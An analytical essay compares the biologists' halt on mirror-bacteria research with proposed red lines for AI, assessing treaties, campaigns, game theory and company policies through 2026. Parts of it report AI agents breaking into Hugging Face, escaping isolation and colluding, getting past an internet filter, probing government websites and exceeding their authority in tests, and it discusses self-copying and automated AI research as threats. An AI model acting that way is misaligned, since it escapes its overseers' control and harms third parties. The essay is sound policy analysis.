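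The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. According to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, supporters included Nobel laureates, former heads of state and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The campaign let governments choose the lines. Its later workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, offensive cyber abilities, lethal autonomous weapons, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from one of the campaign's organisers, also covered AI control of critical infrastructure. The biologists opposed only one organism, whereas an agreement on all of these areas would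 need separate definitions and tests for each, and different countries and companies would object to different parts.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a shorter statement. Its signatories demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. *The perpetual technological cage* reproduces the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed the Beijing statement, described the proposed prohibition in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

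Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. By his reasoning, the signatories would need an officially approved institution to build what they want to prohibit. Biologists have a similar problem, but molecular symmetry lets them predict some of what a mirror bacterium would do from experiments on ordinary ones. AI researchers can test weaker systems, but no comparable symmetry lets them infer that a stronger system will behave the same way. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Ball is right that proving safety first would be hard, but if Irving's estimate is even roughly right, that difficulty is a poor reason to build superintelligence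 without the proof.

### Where the campaign stood in November 2026

A month before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UN Secretary-General asked them for safeguards by late 2027.

The talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's six areas, make its slow progress less surprising. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes a week of negotiations in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Seven countries had proposed starting work on a rule book, and the Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Delegates agreed only to keep developing a possible accord until 2028. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that they had been talking for 14 years. Activists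 blamed Russia and the United States, and said that armed drones able to choose their own targets were already in use in some wars. As with mirror bacteria, people raised the danger early, but the countries that would have to stop wanted the weapons.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI prohibitions in the jurisdictions it studied mostly concern how people use AI, whereas the international debate on red lines is largely about what a system can do. It counted 19 provisions aimed at capabilities, of which ten were in the United Arab Emirates, six in Australia and three in India. A rule about use is easier to write because officials can already recognize fraud or illegal surveillance, but it applies only after somebody has built the system. The equivalent for mirror life would be a law that allowed anyone to make the bacterium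 and punished them for releasing it.

On 9 November seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, voluntarily signed a text in Paris promising to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. An interruption mechanism applies to a system that already exists, so planning one doesn't commit a company to not building a system.

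### Writers who compare mirror life with AI

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* asked in May 2026 why a small group of biologists had stopped a line of research when some of the most powerful people in technology had failed to do the same for AI. It credited five conditions that held at once for mirror life: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small enough to coordinate, no government thought that its standing depended on winning, and the leading researchers were willing to give up their own projects.

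The columnist suggested that researchers might have carried on if any of the five had been missing, but one case cannot establish that. Biologists kept to the 1974 pause without agreeing that recombinant DNA would cause uncontainable harm, although that pause was short. Still, the list is a useful measure of how far AI is from the same position. AI experts disagree about the danger, investors have put enormous sums into the relevant capabilities, and the American and Chinese governments both want to be ahead.

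James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, had planned to work on AI safety before he heard about mirror life. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that AI and nuclear technology combine massive risks with potentially massive benefits, while the foreseeable benefits of mirror life are "really quite minor". He also did not expect strong commercial reasons to make it. This was part of why he thought the problem could be solved, so he would presumably expect AI to be a harder problem.

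Smith also argued that researchers can reverse a mistaken pause but cannot take back published knowledge. Supporters of an AI pause make a similar argument, which wolajacy (2026) disputes in the forum essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. According to wolajacy, AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into a long slump. Wolajacy also thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

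Pausing AI would indeed cost more than pausing mirror-life research, which had a few million dollars in funding. But according to the same essay, computer chips would keep improving during the slump, so the loss from a pause would be a delay, possibly a long one, whereas the loss from an uncontrollable system might be permanent. Smith's argument still holds for AI, though less strongly than for mirror bacteria.

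Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who studied technologies that people chose not to build, wrote in Verfassungsblog in 2022 that past restraint was easier when a single institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. He added that these features seemed absent or weaker for AI. Public opinion may have changed since. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans in a Future of Life Institute poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

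Maas and Smith both find encouragement in older treaties. Smith's favourite example is the late-1970s convention against using weather as a weapon, which he called a ban on a technology that didn't yet exist. But Maas credits treaties with ending weather-control programmes from the Vietnam War era. If he is right, governments gave up something they had tried and found to be of limited use. That offers some encouragement to people who want to restrict existing AI systems, but it is little evidence about whether governments would renounce a capability in advance.

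These comparisons are consistent with both a hopeful and a sceptical reading of the mirror-life case. On the hopeful reading, people such as Kate Adamala and John Glass wanted a result but stopped when they heard a good argument against it, without an accident or a law to force them. Their decision is then evidence against the claim that scientists will always build whatever they can. On the sceptical reading, they gave up a distant goal that had few users and almost no market. The continuing work on the mirror ribosome supports the sceptical reading, because it suggests that researchers stopped holding back at roughly the point where their work could lead to useful products. AI developers are a better test of the hopeful reading, since they would have to give up something they can sell.

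### How AI compares on each condition

The most obvious difference is timing. Mirror bacteria were usually estimated to be 10 to 30 years away, whereas some of the abilities on the Beijing list were already appearing in AI systems by 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) mentions a warning by researchers in September that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth, could arrive in as few as three years. A treaty that took as long as the talks on autonomous weapons would arrive more than a decade late.

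AI also lacks a threshold that everyone would recognise. A cell either reproduces or it doesn't, although even biologists argue about which step towards a mirror cell should count. AI systems improve by degrees, and Evans and colleagues warned against setting a limit on a continuous scale. A system may also do a task in one test and fail at it in a slightly different one. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that developers might reach a fixed threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal". Such a false alarm would make the next line harder to defend. Another researcher called fixed lines too rigid for a technology that changes so fast.

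The benefits of AI are harder to separate from its dangers than those of mirror biology. Drug developers can get mirror medicines without mirror bacteria, and the technology investor Geoff Ralston thinks something similar is possible for AI. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks developers to stop building systems that rapidly improve themselves and to work instead on specialised ones, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This would allow a lot of medical research to continue, but it would not preserve everything that customers pay for, because a general system that can repair a company's software can usually find the weaknesses in somebody else's.

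The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the same difficulty. It would restrict research that materially advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, while allowing applied work that does not advance general abilities. But the restricted research includes designing more efficient AI chips, which would also run the harmless applications. The equivalent for mirror life would be limits on ordinary biochemistry, which the 38 authors took care to avoid. The draft also cites a 1946 American law that made some nuclear information secret by default. RAND's advisers on mirror life, by contrast, preferred openness, partly because secret work makes other countries suspicious.

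The small number of AI developers is more encouraging. Training the most advanced systems is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and their leaders know one another. Most of them could attend a single meeting, much as David Relman's group could talk to the main laboratories in person. The number of developers may grow as comparable systems become cheaper to build, and there is the same worry about mirror bacteria.

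Far more money is going into AI than went into mirror cells. The 2019 grant for a mirror cell was $4 million. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that shortly after the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan to work towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. That is more than 13,000 times the size of the grant. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the plan as a reason not to stop, since China would carry on.

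*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to ask whether a pause would be against a country's interest. A small change to the two-laboratory game from the discussion of mirror bacteria shows why it might not be. In that game, each side got 3 points if both refrained and 1 if both raced, while a side that raced alone got 4 and left its rival with 0. Suppose that racing also carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would take 20 points from each side, an average loss of 2 each. Racing alone then yields 2 points, less than the 3 from shared restraint, so neither side wants to start.

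If the rival is already racing, the best choice depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If the chance of disaster stays at 10 per cent, joining is worth −1 and holding back is worth −2, so a sensible player joins. If the chance doubles to 20 per cent, joining is worth −3, so holding back is better. The numbers are invented, but they show how a company could sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Much also depends on whether the players agree about the risk. A player who puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent values racing alone at 3.6 and will race even when its rival holds back.

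Verification may be easier for AI than for mirror bacteria in one respect. A large training run needs a data centre with thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power, while a laboratory could, given enough time, assemble mirror molecules in an ordinary building. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that allow reporting, verification and independent audits. The advantage lasts only until training ends, because a finished model is a set of computer files, and anyone who steals or receives a copy can run it on far less equipment than training required.

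Governments have not built a system to check for breaches of AI red lines. Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. They put the annual budget of the main federal testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers had released 59 notable models in the previous year, and British developers had released one. China has more regulation but no single specialised agency. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time.

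### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies have also written thresholds, which name a dangerous level of ability in advance and state what the company will do if a model reaches it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

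This is how the player in the game behaves when its rival is already racing. Anthropic could argue that a careful company that stops alone only leaves AI development to careless ones. RAND's researchers rejected that reasoning for mirror life, because a second mirror bacterium would protect nobody from the first. The argument is more plausible for AI, since a safer system might help defend against a dangerous one. But every company can consider itself the careful one, and a promise to stop only when comfortably ahead will rarely apply in a close race.

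On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level its policy calls Critical for cyberattacks. This was about seven months after OpenAI first launched a model at the level below. It began releasing Astra two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

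Restricting access probably keeps many criminals from using the model. The threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards but did not stop it from building or releasing the model. The biologists asked whether anyone should make mirror bacteria at all. By that standard, the decision about Critical cyber abilities should have come before the model had them.

OpenAI did stop some work that summer. In July, its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, likely broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In late September, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the wider pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training, while the Associated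 Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

These decisions support the hopeful reading. OpenAI held back a nearly finished product in a competitive market, and probably gave up far more by doing so than any signatory of the 2024 statement did. But it acted after its systems had misbehaved, and it planned to resume training once it was confident of additional safeguards. Each moratorium was self-imposed and covered particular models at one company.

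Industry leaders went further in their public statements. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Cyprus Mail reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in calling for slower development. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) describes the same appeal as a call for a pause, a much stronger request. There was similar confusion over whether the biologists had asked for a moratorium or a permanent halt.

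This is the closest parallel in AI to Adamala and Glass publicly opposing their own goal, because the people best placed to win the race asked for it to slow down. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. But unlike the biologists, the chief executives did not name a capability they would never build.

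They also have interests that the biologists did not. A slowdown might protect the leading companies from competitors, and Chinese state media accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said that slowing down would only help China. The danger could be real despite these objections, but they show that a request to stop is less persuasive when it comes from someone in the lead.

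On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Lee and Hedlin add that it does not require companies to report problems to regulators. Earlier in the year, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) had judged AI companies' voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six measures of good governance and "strained" on the other two, partly because nothing outside the company takes over when its internal safety arrangements fail. The new auditors could reduce that weakness if companies give them real access. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning.

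### Three candidate lines

The chances of early renunciation depend on which capability a red line would forbid. The table applies the same conditions to three candidates. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence available in November 2026.

| Condition | Copying itself without approval | AI research without human direction | Help with novel biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Short, since many of the skills exist | Perhaps a few years | Short or uncertain |
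| Recognisable threshold | Fairly good in a controlled test | Poor | Poor, and risky to test |
| Benefits separable from the danger | Yes for the act, no for the skills | Hardly at all | Largely |
| Contenders | Few now, more as models spread | Few | Few now, more as models spread |
| Money at stake | Little in the act itself | Very large | Little |
| Verification | Possible before release, hard afterwards | Needs people inside the companies | Needs trusted testers |
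| Time for early renunciation | Mostly past | Still open, but short | Past for some help, open for the worst |

#### Copying itself without approval

An AI system would cross this line if it could put a working copy of itself on other computers and keep it running without anyone's agreement. The danger somewhat resembles that of a mirror bacterium, because people might be unable to remove something that copies itself. A tester can check for this ability by giving the system a closed network and watching whether a working copy appears.

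No company needs a product that copies itself against its owner's wishes. Companies run thousands of copies of a model, but their staff can start those. However, a model that copies itself needs to write software, manage servers and get around obstacles, and these skills are much of what customers want from an AI agent. A company can therefore forbid self-copying much more easily than it can remove the ability to do it.

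The Hugging Face attack shows how far some of those skills had developed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the AI testing organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. This is evidence that agents escaped their limits and worked together, but not that a model copied its own files and maintained itself elsewhere. Still, the Beijing scientists asked that no system "be able to" do this without approval, and developers have kept improving most of the abilities it requires.

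It is therefore mostly too late to renounce self-copying in AI at an early stage. Governments could still require companies to test models for self-copying before release, limit which computers an agent can reach, and withdraw models that fail. These rules would manage an ability that is close or already present. They resemble laboratory containment, which the biologists considered inadequate for mirror bacteria.

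#### AI research without human direction

Here the final step still seems to lie ahead. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built the equivalent of a research intern, which does defined tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced that rating, so it deserves some caution. Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which they gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

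People who fear this ability think it could set off a rapid cycle in which each AI system builds a better one. The cycle would also leave less time for other decisions. Common Dreams' *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes Altman as saying in 2025 that OpenAI had "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Of the candidates for a red line, this is the one that companies could still give up before they have it, as the biologists did.

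The other conditions are about as unfavorable as they could be. Several companies are openly trying to build automated research, which would help them with every other product. The threshold is also imprecise. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could replace a junior researcher within three months, according to the model's system card. Eleven said it was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought it already could. Anthropic then asked those five to clarify their answers and reported a final count of zero out of 16. The five may well have misunderstood the question, but a treaty could hardly rest on a method that depends so much on interviews with the company's own employees.

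Five participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* preferred transparency to fixed limits. They wanted companies to report how much of their research they had automated, so that people could decide what to do as the work developed. This resembles the staged reviews that Evans and colleagues proposed for mirror research, which a contributor to Issues in Science and Technology called "stop and think" lines. Both approaches are useful only if somebody has the power and enough time to stop the work, and automated research might leave very little time.

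A red line about decisions might be easier to check than one about ability. For example, companies could agree that no AI system may start training a more capable successor unless a named person has reviewed and approved the plan, and an auditor could inspect the records. Companies would be more likely to agree to this rule because it would let them keep most of the benefits of automated research, but people might end up approving plans they no longer understood. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could at least report when that begins to happen.

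#### Help with novel biological weapons

The case for a red line is strongest for AI systems that help people create new diseases, where it also most resembles the case against mirror bacteria. Almost nobody wants such a system, and a company loses few honest customers by refusing to help with this. Countries whose governments disagree about nearly everything else would be exposed to the same epidemic.

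The Beijing scientists opposed any system that would "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Developers may have already built one. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It therefore seems too late to renounce some help to capable groups before it exists, but there may still be time to renounce the more dangerous ability to devise new weapons.

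Measuring that ability is difficult because a realistic test could produce information that nobody should have. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by using the already published warning about mirror life to see whether AI models could foresee a new kind of threat. Few other dangers are both unfamiliar and safe to discuss in public, so governments will need trusted testers who can work confidentially.

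Smith's lesson from gene editing also applies to AI. If a norm lets people go right up to the edge of a dangerous act, it will fail when somebody takes the last step, so he wants lines that leave a margin of safety. AI developers could keep the most hazardous research out of their training data, as well as blocking dangerous requests after training. Some legitimate scientists would then get worse help and have to apply for access to specialised systems. That drawback is real but small compared with giving up general AI, much as the biologists gave up only the mirror organism and kept mirror medicines.

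Leaving the knowledge out of a model would also protect against theft better than a filter, since somebody who steals a model can remove its filters. It would work only if the makers of freely downloadable models, including those in China, did the same. That would be hard to arrange, but American and Chinese biosecurity specialists have already agreed unofficially, in the statement by NTI and CACDA, that nobody should create mirror organisms. The two countries have no comparable agreement to keep people in charge of AI research.
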